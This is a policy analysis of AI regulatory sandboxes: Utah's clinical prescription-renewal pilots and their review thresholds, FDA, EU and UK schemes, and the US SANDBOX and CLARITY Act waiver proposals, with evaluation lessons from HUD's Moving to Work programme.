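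TEMPO, a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025, goes furthest. Many medical devices need FDA authorisation before they can be sold, but under TEMPO the agency can choose not to enforce that requirement against selected makers of digital devices for heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health. The companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform in real use, and the devices must serve patients in ACCESS, a Medicare programme that ties payment to improvements in patients' health. The same outcomes can therefore affect both the FDA's view of a device and the income of the clinic that uses it, which gives the clinic a reason to record them favourably.

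### Who admits participants and who watches them

In Utah, the Office and the head of the agency that enforces the rule must both sign an agreement. The applicant must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring risks, and a product whose possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks. It must also limit the test's size and length to suit the risk. The applicant may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the agency must approve them.

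For clinical products, officials first look at the rules the company wants relaxed. Outside clinicians then review the proposal, a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comments on it, and the company revises it, usually several times. The Office has said that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

The working group exists because of a dispute over the Doctronic agreement. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch, and that a physician still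 approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

The physician's approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the Board's worry about the later phases, when the AI will send out renewals before a physician sees them. Doctronic also promised in its proposal, which the state had already accepted as part of the agreement, to share its benchmark results with the Board. The Office has since included the Board in its reviews, and the directors invited Board members to review the pilot's data with them.

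The Office also recruits companies and negotiates their exemptions while judging how those exemptions have gone, and these two jobs can conflict. The original law aimed to encourage the "development" of AI in the state, according to the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024). In 2026 the legislature changed this goal to "responsible deployment" and allowed two 12-month extensions instead of the one recorded in FindLaw's *Program extension*, so an exemption can now last three years. The current law also provides for "joint interpretation agreements", which only clarify how a rule applies to an AI product. This part of Utah's scheme is similar to AI Airlock.

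In Europe the national authority admits participants, supervises them and writes the exit report. It must tell applicants its decision within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. The MHRA and the FDA choose participants for their own schemes.

### How clinicians step back

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots, which the Office announced on 5 October 2026. Expect Fitness will use questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and to draft home exercise plans for them. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs that a patient may be suicidal. Nolla Health will score acne from photographs of the face taken from five angles and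 choose a treatment from a short list of creams and gels.

Nolla and Expect do more than Doctronic did, because their systems assess a condition and start a treatment. The Office limits the risk by keeping the tasks narrow. For example, Nolla may not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills.

In all three, clinicians begin by checking the AI's decisions before they reach the patient and do less as evidence builds up. Physical therapists, for example, will review Expect's plans in the first phase. The two earlier refill companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, follow the same pattern. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published Legion's thresholds, and comparing them with the others shows how much the conditions for moving to the next phase can vary.

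| Pilot | Review before the drug is sent | Review afterwards | Later sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Measures named, with no figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
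| Nolla Health | Every prescription in the phase, by two physicians | Every case in the phase | At least 10% | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the system hand the case to a physician. A separate rule for hard stops is useful because agreement rates give minor disagreements and dangerous mistakes the same weight. Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

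Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was much weaker than it looked because its list had 191 drugs. That would have averaged 1.3 cases per drug, so a problem with a single drug could easily have been missed. The Office has since required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group moves to the next stage.

Even 250 perfect cases prove less than one might think. If 1.2% of renewals were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none:

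(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

A clean first phase therefore makes a danger rate much above 1 in 80 unlikely, but it can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero.

The final phase has a similar weakness. Suppose a company renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, and two of them are dangerous. A physician who reads a random 5% would find a dangerous one about once every ten months. In this phase, the pilot therefore depends mostly on patients, pharmacists and the company to report harm. In Nolla's and Expect's pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full human review.

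### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. So, in the physicians' judgment, the AI recommended renewal too soon in six or seven of every 100 requests and escalated about nine unnecessarily.

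When the first physician held back a renewal, a second reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. The second review could raise the rate but not lower it, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had held back. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. Nolla's 95% threshold falls between the two rates, and neither rate would meet Legion's threshold.

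Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap to the fact that physicians also disagree with each other, which may be right but needs measuring. An AI that matches a physician 91% of the time is doing as well as a colleague if two physicians who read the same files disagree about 9% of them, but much worse if they disagree about 2%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish their AI's disagreement rate next to a measured rate between humans. Nolla's first phase could produce that baseline, since two physicians will read every case.

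The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent fall or a new painkiller, the physician might not have known anything was missing. The sample was also small. The Office has begun an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knew which escalations were overcautious. The Office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. After tuning, the published rates would describe an older version. TechTarget cites a related concern from Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that vendors may change an accepted tool substantially without facing the scrutiny it got at the start.

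The early safety evidence was good but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months after launch, records no reports from the company or the public of serious incidents. By then the Office had received two monthly reports. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

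According to the same page, there is no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of those measures are due in later phases. The main promised benefit is that easier renewals will help people keep taking their medicine. To test this, the Office would need to know how regularly these patients took their medicine before they used Doctronic. Pharmacy dispensing records could probably supply this baseline, and HUD's experience with late baselines suggests it would be easier to arrange now than at the end.

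### Changing the terms during the pilot

Doctronic can see which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but it doesn't necessarily see the patient's medical record, which might show a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis or that a doctor has stopped the drug. Critics wanted the state to make access to records a condition of renewal. In its May memorandum, the Office considered requiring access, encouraging it or making no change, and recommended encouraging it. Doctronic would ask patients on their first or second visit to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would note the reasons of those who declined.

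The main argument against a strict requirement is access. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the pilot is meant to help some of them. The Office also pointed out that other channels operate without full records. Pharmacists in Utah, as in most states, can give an emergency refill based on what they have dispensed before. Telehealth companies routinely renew prescriptions for people they have never seen.

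The Office recognised the limits of these comparisons. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service deals with. The Office answered that the list already left out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the same memorandum recommends recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current lab values for patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots. All four drugs were on the list, so records were still needed more than the Office's answer implied.

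The Office also judged that the benefit of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk. It wrote that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users". People who choose Doctronic might be healthier than average and comfortable with apps, or they might have been unable to get an appointment anywhere. Asking patients why they refuse to share their records would provide information only about people who came to the service.

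Medical records could improve the evidence as well as the care. Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of, and a patient hospitalized after a bad prescription renewal may never tell the company. If evaluators could link renewals to hospital records, they could count such cases without relying on Doctronic or the patient.

Other terms have changed too. Doctronic and the Office agreed to narrow the early data collection to safety and leave economic and health effects for later. The Office has also taken two drugs off the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches. Each change is easy to defend, because a regulator should fix known problems even if that makes the data less consistent. But the service will differ somewhat between the pilot's first and last months, so anyone who compares them will need a dated list of the changes.

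### What participants report and what the public can read

Each month Doctronic sends the Office the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, the number that physicians reviewed, and the rates at which the physicians and the AI agreed. It also sends complaints, observations from its own physicians and a random selection of anonymised cases. It must file a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. Nolla and Expect must also file quarterly reports.

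Utah's statute still requires the Office to audit participants regularly while an agreement is in force, and the Office says it verifies the key figures. It also says that outside auditors and academic health organisations review anonymised decision logs from Nolla's and Expect's pilots. If these reviews are thorough, they will replace at least some of the scrutiny that the Division has agreed to forgo.

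The public can read the signed agreements, including the full list of drugs for each prescribing pilot. The Office expects companies to publish quarterly updates that give the current phase, the date of each phase change and the results that led to it, and a general description of the cases where physicians overruled the AI. Each company must also send the Office an annual report by the end of its eleventh month, around the time an extension request is due. The Office reports to a legislative committee every year before 30 November.

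EU law puts more emphasis on the authority's exit report, which the company can cite in later audits. The report sets out what the company did, the results and the lessons, but the public sees it only if the company and the authority both agree. National authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports. In September 2026 the Commission made a proposal on sharing sandbox results. Under current law, a regulator elsewhere may learn that a sandbox exists and roughly what it covers, but not how a particular system performed.

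The MHRA writes up each phase of AI Airlock and published its Phase 2 report in June 2026. Companies in TEMPO collect the performance data and send it to the FDA.

| Choice | Utah | EU national sandboxes | AI Airlock | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules relaxed | Enforcement of named licensing, conduct and telehealth rules | Fines, for companies that follow guidance in good faith; some limits on reusing personal data | None | Enforcement of authorisation before sale |
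| Rules kept | Federal law, privacy law, patients' right to sue | The Act's requirements; liability for damage | All device rules | Rules outside the FDA's stated discretion |
| Supervisor | The Office, with the agency that enforces the rule | National authority | MHRA | FDA |
| Human review | All cases before, all cases after, then a sample | Set in each plan | No phase-out, since products are not released early | Set product by product |
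| Reports | Monthly and annual, from company to Office | Exit report from the authority; yearly report on the sandbox | Findings by phase, from the MHRA | Real-world performance data, from company to FDA |
| Published | Signed agreements; five months of Doctronic results | Spanish guides to the Act; exit reports only by consent | Phase reports | Terms of the pilot |

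## Waivers proposed in the US Congress

Utah can promise not to enforce its own licensing rules, but it cannot release a company from federal rules. Two bills in Congress, neither of which is law, would create federal waivers. The SANDBOX Act would let companies ask for relief from any federal agency's rules. A section of the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would do something similar for banks, lenders and other financial companies.

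The White House supported the idea before either text reached the Senate floor. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged the creation of a regulatory sandbox for AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, had already called for one, and he introduced his bill seven weeks after the Plan came out.

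The *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750), a 2025 Senate bill, would place its waiver programme in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP would have a year to open the programme, which would close 12 years after that.

### An application, step by step

Suppose a federal agency requires a human inspector to check the brakes of freight wagons, and a company wants to use cameras and AI instead. The company applies to OSTP, naming each rule it wants waived, giving its reasons and proposing how long the waiver should last. It must also describe a benefit, which can be to consumers, the economy or just the company's own efficiency, and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks.

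The bill covers agency rules, guidance and bulletins, but leaves statutes in force. OSTP could therefore lift the inspection duty if it came from an agency rule, even one that Congress had told the agency to write, but not if Congress had written the duty itself into a statute.

OSTP sends the application within 14 days to every agency whose rules are involved. Each agency has 90 days to approve or refuse it, and may request one 30-day extension. The agency must consult businesses and technical experts, then weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so an unfairly refused loan would probably not count. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it could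 not approve part of the request or a safer version.

If an agency misses the deadline, the director must presume that it does not object and may proceed. This protects companies from agencies that never answer. But an agency may fail to answer because it has too few staff, a problem that also slowed HUD's reviews of Moving to Work.

A company that receives a refusal can appeal to the director of OSTP, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. If it does, the director approves the application. The director may also apply for a waiver of any rule whose removal he thinks would advance AI, and companies could then apply to use any waiver he obtains. If an agency refuses one of his applications, he writes the response to its objections and, on a plain reading of the text, also decides whether that response is sufficient.

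A waiver takes effect only when the company signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The agreement lists the waived rules and the steps the company must take to reduce the risks. It is unclear from the bill what happens if an overruled agency head declines to sign. OSTP must supply the agreement within 45 days of approval. If there is no refusal or extension, the company should therefore have it within 149 days of a complete application (14 + 90 + 45).

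As long as the company keeps to the agreement, no agency may fine or prosecute it for breaking the waived rules. Consumers can still sue for actual damages or a court order. The company must tell the public that it is in the programme, and report within 72 hours any incident that harms a consumer's health, causes economic damage or involves an unfair practice. In the freight example, the people most at risk are train crews and those who live beside the track. Few of them are consumers of the inspection service, so officials would have to cover them specifically in the agreement.

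A waiver lasts two years, and the company may request up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The director must renew unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and failed to fix the breach. A bad safety record could count as a material change, and the company would then have to apply again. But the company does not have to show that the waiver has produced any benefit, and the agency has no vote on renewal. The director can revoke a waiver only after giving the company at least 30 days to correct a breach. The bill contains no separate power to halt a dangerous test immediately, so an agency that wanted one would need to write it into the agreement.

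### The bill as a research design

The bill's stated purposes are to encourage AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. They do not include finding out whether a rule is needed, although the procedure for repealing rules depends on that.

A participant would report to OSTP three times in the first two years, on about day 40, in month 13 and in month 23. The reports would cover the number of consumers served, the risks and how the participant is handling them, any unforeseen risks, any harmful incidents and what it did to repair the harm, and the benefits of the waiver. The participant could support the benefits with studies, surveys or financial figures "if applicable". The last report and the request for renewal would both be due 30 days before the term ends, so the director would have a month to read two years of results, with renewal as the default.

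The bill doesn't require anyone to check the reports, though the company must keep its records and the director may ask to see them. The reports go to OSTP, while the agency that wrote the rule, which presumably knows most about the hazard, is entitled only to notices of incidents. OSTP is a policy office with no inspectors of its own, and the bill would also have it promote AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a similar conflict, but Utah law at least requires it to audit participants.

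The U.S. Senate bill doesn't require a baseline, a comparison group or an independent evaluator. An agency could require all three in an agreement, as conditions for reducing risk, but a hurried agency probably wouldn't.

This matters because of what OSTP does with the results. Every year, soon after 1 May, the director sends Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because participants could "operate safely" without them. Suppose the cameras check 20,000 wagons over two years, and on average miss one more dangerous fault per 20,000 wagons than a human inspector would. The chance that they miss no extra fault during the test is

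(1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.37

So the worse system would look as safe as the inspector more than a third of the time, even if someone found every fault. The company would probably never hear of some of the faults, because most faulty brakes do not cause an accident on the next journey.

Someone could find those faults by rechecking wagons. Suppose a second rule requires an outside inspector to recheck a sample every year. The company could ask for relief from both rules in one application, because the bill has no list of protected rules and no exception for audits. An audit duty that Congress wrote into a statute would still apply, and so would the bill's own reporting duties. The agency could refuse to waive the recheck, but the director could overrule the agency on appeal.

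The design has some strengths. Each application must name the rules involved, and the agency must list the foreseeable risks before the test starts. Later reports can then be compared with those predictions, a comparison HUD could not make for many of its housing activities. OSTP must also give Congress an annual report with the name of every participant, the number of consumers affected, any harm to the public, and all the papers from applicants, agencies and the director. A congressional committee could learn a good deal from these files, but the public might see less, since companies need not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information.

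Waivers that the director obtains himself could also improve the evidence. If 15 companies used the same waiver, evaluators could look for a pattern across the companies, which is hard to do when a single company has its own set of exemptions. But a waiver that any company can apply to use is close to a repeal, and Congress would not yet have voted on repealing the rule.

After Congress receives the director's list, any member may introduce a joint resolution that repeals or amends the rules on it. Committees have ten legislative days to act on the resolution before they lose control of it. The House may debate it for up to two hours, and the Senate may not debate whether to take it up. Both chambers must finish within 60 legislative days. The resolution then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

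The general idea is reasonable, and ACUS gives similar advice about rules that agencies often waive. But the number of waivers mostly measures how many companies dislike a rule. The bill also requires the director to explain why each rule that companies have asked to have waived "should be amended or repealed", including rules that an agency declined to waive. This may be a drafting error, but read literally, it would prevent the director from reporting that a rule turned out to be worth keeping.

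### AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act

A version of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* that predates the sponsors' last revision, of September 2026, contains a narrower scheme. Section 10509 requires six financial regulators to each open an "AI Innovation Lab": the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the agencies that oversee credit unions and housing finance. Each lab is an office that handles applications and need not have an isolated test environment or technical staff.

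A company proposes a financial product that makes "substantial use" of AI and submits an "alternative compliance strategy". In the strategy, it names a regulation it wants waived or modified and suggests another way to comply. For example, a lender that must give rejected applicants its reasons in a set form might propose using a chatbot to explain them. The company must also show that the project would serve the public or consumers, improve something such as efficiency or competition, and not endanger the financial system or national security. It proposes an end date and limits on the project's size.

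The regulator must approve the application if it "more likely than not" meets these standards. The regulator has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. If it still has not decided, the application takes effect automatically. Under the SANDBOX Act, a person at least still decides whether to proceed if an agency does not respond.

During the project, the regulator may enforce the regulation only in the way the strategy sets out, and the other five regulators generally may not enforce it. All six can still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices. They can also ask a court to stop a project that puts consumers in immediate danger or threatens markets, which is quicker than the 30-day notice under the SANDBOX Act. If a company's application fails, the regulator may not act over the proposed project for 30 days, except by going to court.

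Section 10509 requires a company seeking relief from a rule, including an audit regulation, to propose another way of complying. It also leaves the ordinary examination of banks in place. In these respects it protects the evidence better than the SANDBOX Act, but it is weaker on disclosure. It sets no reporting duties for companies, though a regulator could add some as a condition, and it does not require companies to tell customers that they are part of a test. Each regulator sends Congress an annual report on outcomes, but the report may contain only aggregated findings and may not name participants, so an outside researcher could not match a company's test to complaints, court cases or lending data. The section also requires no baseline, comparison group or independent evaluator.

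Section 10501 of the same bill proposes a more careful model, a "Micro-Innovation Sandbox" at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that would be open only to companies with 25 employees or fewer.

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs | Micro-Innovation Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules a company can escape | Rules and guidance of any federal agency | Regulations of six financial agencies | Securities and commodities law, except rules against fraud |
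| If the regulator never answers | OSTP may proceed | Automatic approval after 240 days | Company may start after 180 business days |
| Longest term | 10 years | No maximum | 3 years |
| Limit on size | Left to the agreement | Proposed by the company, set by the regulator | $20 million of customers' and investors' money |
| Company reports | Three in the first two years | Left to the regulator | Every six months |
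| Measure of success | None fixed in advance | None fixed in advance | Milestones and metrics in the application |
| Published | Notice to consumers | Nothing about individual companies | Application and updates, less confidential parts |

### Supporters and critics

Cruz argues that "outdated or inflexible" federal rules hold AI developers back, and that if the United States loses its lead, China will shape the technology around surveillance and coercion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute support his bill. His argument is a reason to find out which rules heavily burden developers and protect nobody, but it does not identify those rules, and the bill's reports are a poor way to find them.

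Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told a Senate hearing that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty" and that sandboxes prevent a patchwork of rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. A single office that takes an application to several agencies at once would save companies work. But competitors could end up under different rules for years, which would also be a patchwork. Kratsios would also hear the appeals.

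Consumer groups object to the length and breadth of the relief. The National Consumer Law Center joined other groups in opposing waivers of federal law for "up to a decade", according to its *Letter opposing S.2750*. In IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox*, Cruz responds that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This is true of statutes and ordinary negligence liability, which the bill leaves alone, but not of waived rules. In the freight example, a company with AI cameras could send out wagons that no inspector had checked, while a company without AI would break the law by doing the same. The bill is meant to create this difference, so its supporters would do better to defend it than to deny that it exists.

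The dispute over the CLARITY Act is mainly about who bears the risk. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) gives the supporters' view that the Labs would let businesses develop new technology while regulators evaluate the dangers. Critics doubt that businesses need this help. In July, Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other civil rights, labour and consumer organisations wrote to Senate leaders that financial companies already use AI lawfully for customer service, lending decisions and trading. They argued that if a company would break the law without a waiver, its customers should not bear the risk while it profits. Supporters could answer much of this by naming regulations that have stopped useful products.

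The 78 groups also warned that AI can repeat past discrimination in lending, freeze accounts wrongly and give customers false information, and that people harmed under a waiver would have "little to no path for redress". The last claim is overstated, because Section 10509 lifts regulations, not civil rights statutes, and does not bar private lawsuits. But the regulations contain much of the detail, such as what a lender must tell someone it has turned down, and a customer may find it harder to win a case when they no longer bind the lender. In 2015 the FCA acknowledged the same problem with its own waivers.

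Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the CLARITY Act's sandbox provisions another attempt to override state AI laws. Section 10509 gives little support to that claim, because it restricts only enforcement by federal financial agencies. The group also complained that companies could obtain exemptions merely by claiming to be small and innovative. This seems to refer to the Micro-Innovation Sandbox, where a company must describe the risks, propose limits on them and win approval. The complaint still has some force, because an application succeeds if regulators leave it undecided for long enough.

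As the Senate prepared to vote in September, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the AI Now Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and others asked its leaders to stop Section 10509. *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (CDT, 2026) summarises their argument that exemptions from consumer protection law would put people's privacy, money and access to financial opportunities at greater risk, without measures to hold companies accountable.

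The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It argues for better-designed AI sandboxes and suggests learning from those abroad. The SANDBOX Act's sponsors could address many of the objections without giving up the idea, by letting agencies keep the final decision on safety, making renewal depend on results and barring waivers of audit requirements. Those changes would not satisfy critics who oppose any exemption from consumer protection, and they would make the programme less attractive to some companies.

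### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the SANDBOX Act, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction when last checked in June 2026.

The CLARITY Act came much closer. The House passed a version by 294 to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own in May 2026. On 15 September a Senate motion to take up the bill failed by 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. Mondaq's *U.S. Senate Falls Short On Procedural Vote* (2026) names two principal obstacles, neither of them the AI Labs: the rules meant to stop senior officials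 from profiting from cryptocurrency, and the treatment of interest-like payments on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency.

Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, said on 1 December that they saw a path to a new version of the act in 2027. Their priorities were ethics rules and investor protection. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) reports that Joseph Chalom, chief executive of Sharplink, expects the bill to stay stalled until 2028. The drafters of any new version will have to decide whether to include the AI Labs again.

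## Choosing participants and a comparison group

Under the bills in Congress, only companies that receive waivers would file reports, and the results Utah has published so far cover only Doctronic's patients. Reports like these can show that something changed during a pilot, but they do little to explain why. Recent figures from Moving to Work show that such reports can be badly misleading.

In January 2021, HUD admitted a first group of small housing agencies to the expanded demonstration. In *Evaluation of the Moving to Work Flexibility Cohort* (2024), Geyer, de Sousa and colleagues followed the earnings of tenants who were neither elderly nor disabled. Average household earnings at these agencies rose 52%, from $17,179 in 2021 to $26,037 in 2023. They also rose 52% at similar agencies without an exemption, from $16,492 to $25,047. The recovery from the pandemic probably explains most of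 the increase in both groups. Without the comparison group, an agency could have shown Congress the 52% rise as proof that looser rules get tenants into work.

### Before and after

The weakest design compares participants with their own past. It goes wrong whenever something else changes during the pilot, as it did here, or when the regulator admits participants at an unusually good moment. HUD admitted only agencies it rated "high performers". High scores are partly luck, so a group chosen for them will tend to score a little lower the following year, whatever rules it follows. In a before-and-after study, that drop would look like an effect of the exemption.

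An evaluation can do without a comparison group when the effect is large and immediate and has no other plausible cause. If an agency starts checking incomes every three years instead of every year, its staff will clearly spend fewer hours on income checks. It is harder to tell whether the agency then spends less money. Staff at several agencies told Geyer and colleagues that the new schedules had freed up time, but the evaluators found no fall in cost per household and suggest that agencies may have put the staff to other work.

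### Matching participants with outsiders

A matched comparison measures participants against similar organisations that never had the exemption, rather than against their own past. GAO used this design in its 2018 review of Moving to Work. Using data for 2009 to 2015, it statistically matched the original participants to ordinary agencies with a similar number of households served, location, and county median rent and rental vacancy rate. Matching mattered because the participants were mostly large and in expensive cities, where costs would be high under any rules.

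| Yearly median, 2009–2015 | Participants | Matched agencies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public housing homes occupied | 93% | 96% | −3 points |
| Authorised vouchers in use | 93% | 96% | −3 points |
| Public housing running costs per household | $7,853 | $6,622 | +19% |
| Central office costs per public housing household | $2,745 | $2,520 | +9% |
| Voucher administration per household | $922 | $642 | +43% |
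| Voucher subsidy per household | $8,295 | $6,629 | +25% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. A three-point gap in voucher use means about 30 fewer families with a voucher for every 1,000 that an agency could have issued. Voucher use also varied more around the median among participants than among the matched agencies. The middle half of participants used between 82% and 97% of their vouchers, compared with 92% to 98% for the middle half of the matched agencies.

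GAO rightly did not claim that the exemptions caused any of this, because matching can only remove measured differences. GAO accounted for broad features of each agency and its housing market, but not for particular circumstances such as buildings in poor repair or a large number of homeless applicants. HUD cited circumstances like these to explain the higher costs.

Many of the participants had been exempt for a decade by 2009, so an agency that was already expensive in 1998 would look as if its exemption had made it expensive. The matching may also have hidden part of the effect. An exemption can change the number of households an agency serves, so an agency that had shrunk under its exemption might have been paired with a smaller agency than it would have been otherwise.

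HUD also cannot trace money once an agency has pooled it. In 2015, 19 participants used voucher funds to spend more on public housing than their public housing grants had provided. Agencies also recorded the cost of "local, nontraditional" help under different headings. An agency that used voucher money to house people through a charity would therefore show low voucher use, even though it might have housed just as many people. GAO could not distinguish such an agency from one that had left the money unspent.

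Giulia Cornelli and three co-authors used a similar design to study the UK's financial sandbox in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020). They compared the capital firms raised before and after entering the FCA's scheme with the capital raised by firms that did not enter. Entrants raised about 15% more after entry than the comparison firms, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

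This is better evidence than the FCA's own report on its first year, because it includes firms outside the scheme. But the FCA chose which firms to admit, turning away about two thirds of its first year's applicants, and investors may like the same firms that regulators like. Statistical controls can adjust for a firm's age or size, but much less well for its founders' ability.

The study measured capital raised, not consumer harm, so even a perfect estimate would answer only one of the questions a legislature might ask. A sandbox that persuaded investors to back products that later lost customers money would still do well on this measure. Cornelli and her co-authors also suggest that entry helps partly because investors know too little about young firms, and a place in the scheme reassures them. If the regulator relaxed the same rules for every firm, investors would lose that reassurance,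 so the benefit may depend on admitting only some firms.

### A lottery among housing agencies

Random assignment addresses selection bias by using chance to determine which applicants get the exemption. Motivated applicants are then as likely to get it as unmotivated ones, and with enough applicants the two groups will be similar even in ways nobody has measured.

HUD chose the first expansion group by lottery (Turnham, Buron and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of Cohort 1 of the Moving to Work Demonstration Program Expansion*). To qualify, an agency could have no more than 1,000 homes and vouchers combined, and HUD had to rate it as a high performer. It also had to be up to date with its reports, have no unresolved audit findings, and agree to take part in the evaluation even if it lost the lottery. Fifty-one agencies applied and 43 qualified. In November 2019, HUD staff drew lots by computer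 within each of five regions. They invited 33 agencies to join and kept the other 10 as controls.

HUD had expected about 100 eligible applicants and planned to invite 30, which would have left plenty of controls. When only 43 qualified, it compromised by inviting as many as it could while keeping 10 as controls, which the evaluators advised was the smallest workable number.

Two of the 33 invited agencies never completed their applications, so the group has 31 members. The evaluators still count all 33 as exempt in the analysis, because they can't know which of the 10 controls would also have dropped out. Removing dropouts from only one side would undo the random assignment. The result therefore estimates the effect of being offered an exemption, which will usually be a little weaker than the effect of using one. A control that joins a later expansion group also still counts as a control.

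With so few agencies, chance can still leave the groups unequal. In the 2019 data, before any agency had a waiver, HUD was spending $689 a month per home at the invited agencies and $552 at the controls, a gap of 25%. The evaluators adjusted for each agency's 2020 costs, which helps but does not make up for having only ten controls. They also matched each of the 33 agencies with three others that met the same entry criteria but had not applied. These 99 agencies make the estimates more precise but bring back the doubt about selection. Turnham and colleagues therefore committed in advance to treating the lottery as the stronger evidence if the two comparisons disagreed.

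They also committed to one main measure for each of the programme's three objectives. This was useful because evaluators who test dozens of outcomes will nearly always find one that looks significant, and choosing the main measures beforehand stops them from presenting it as the main finding.

### What happened in the first three years

The expansion moved slowly. Applications opened in October 2018, but HUD didn't publish the final rules until August 2020 and named the 31 agencies in January 2021. Each agency then had to sign an amended contract and get HUD's approval for its list of waivers. The first agencies started using waivers in October 2021. By the end of 2023, 26 of the 31 had used at least one waiver, and they had started 199 of the 279 activities HUD had approved. Most had 7 to 18 months' experience with them. The evaluation's "year 3" is counted from the invitation rather than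 from when agencies changed their policies.

Small agencies had particular trouble because they need about as much time as large ones to rewrite a policy, explain it to tenants and change their software, but have fewer people to do the work. Eleven of the 31 agencies changed their executive director at least once after applying. HUD was also late with a new data system that could accept the new kinds of tenant record, so some agencies put off their changes until it was ready.

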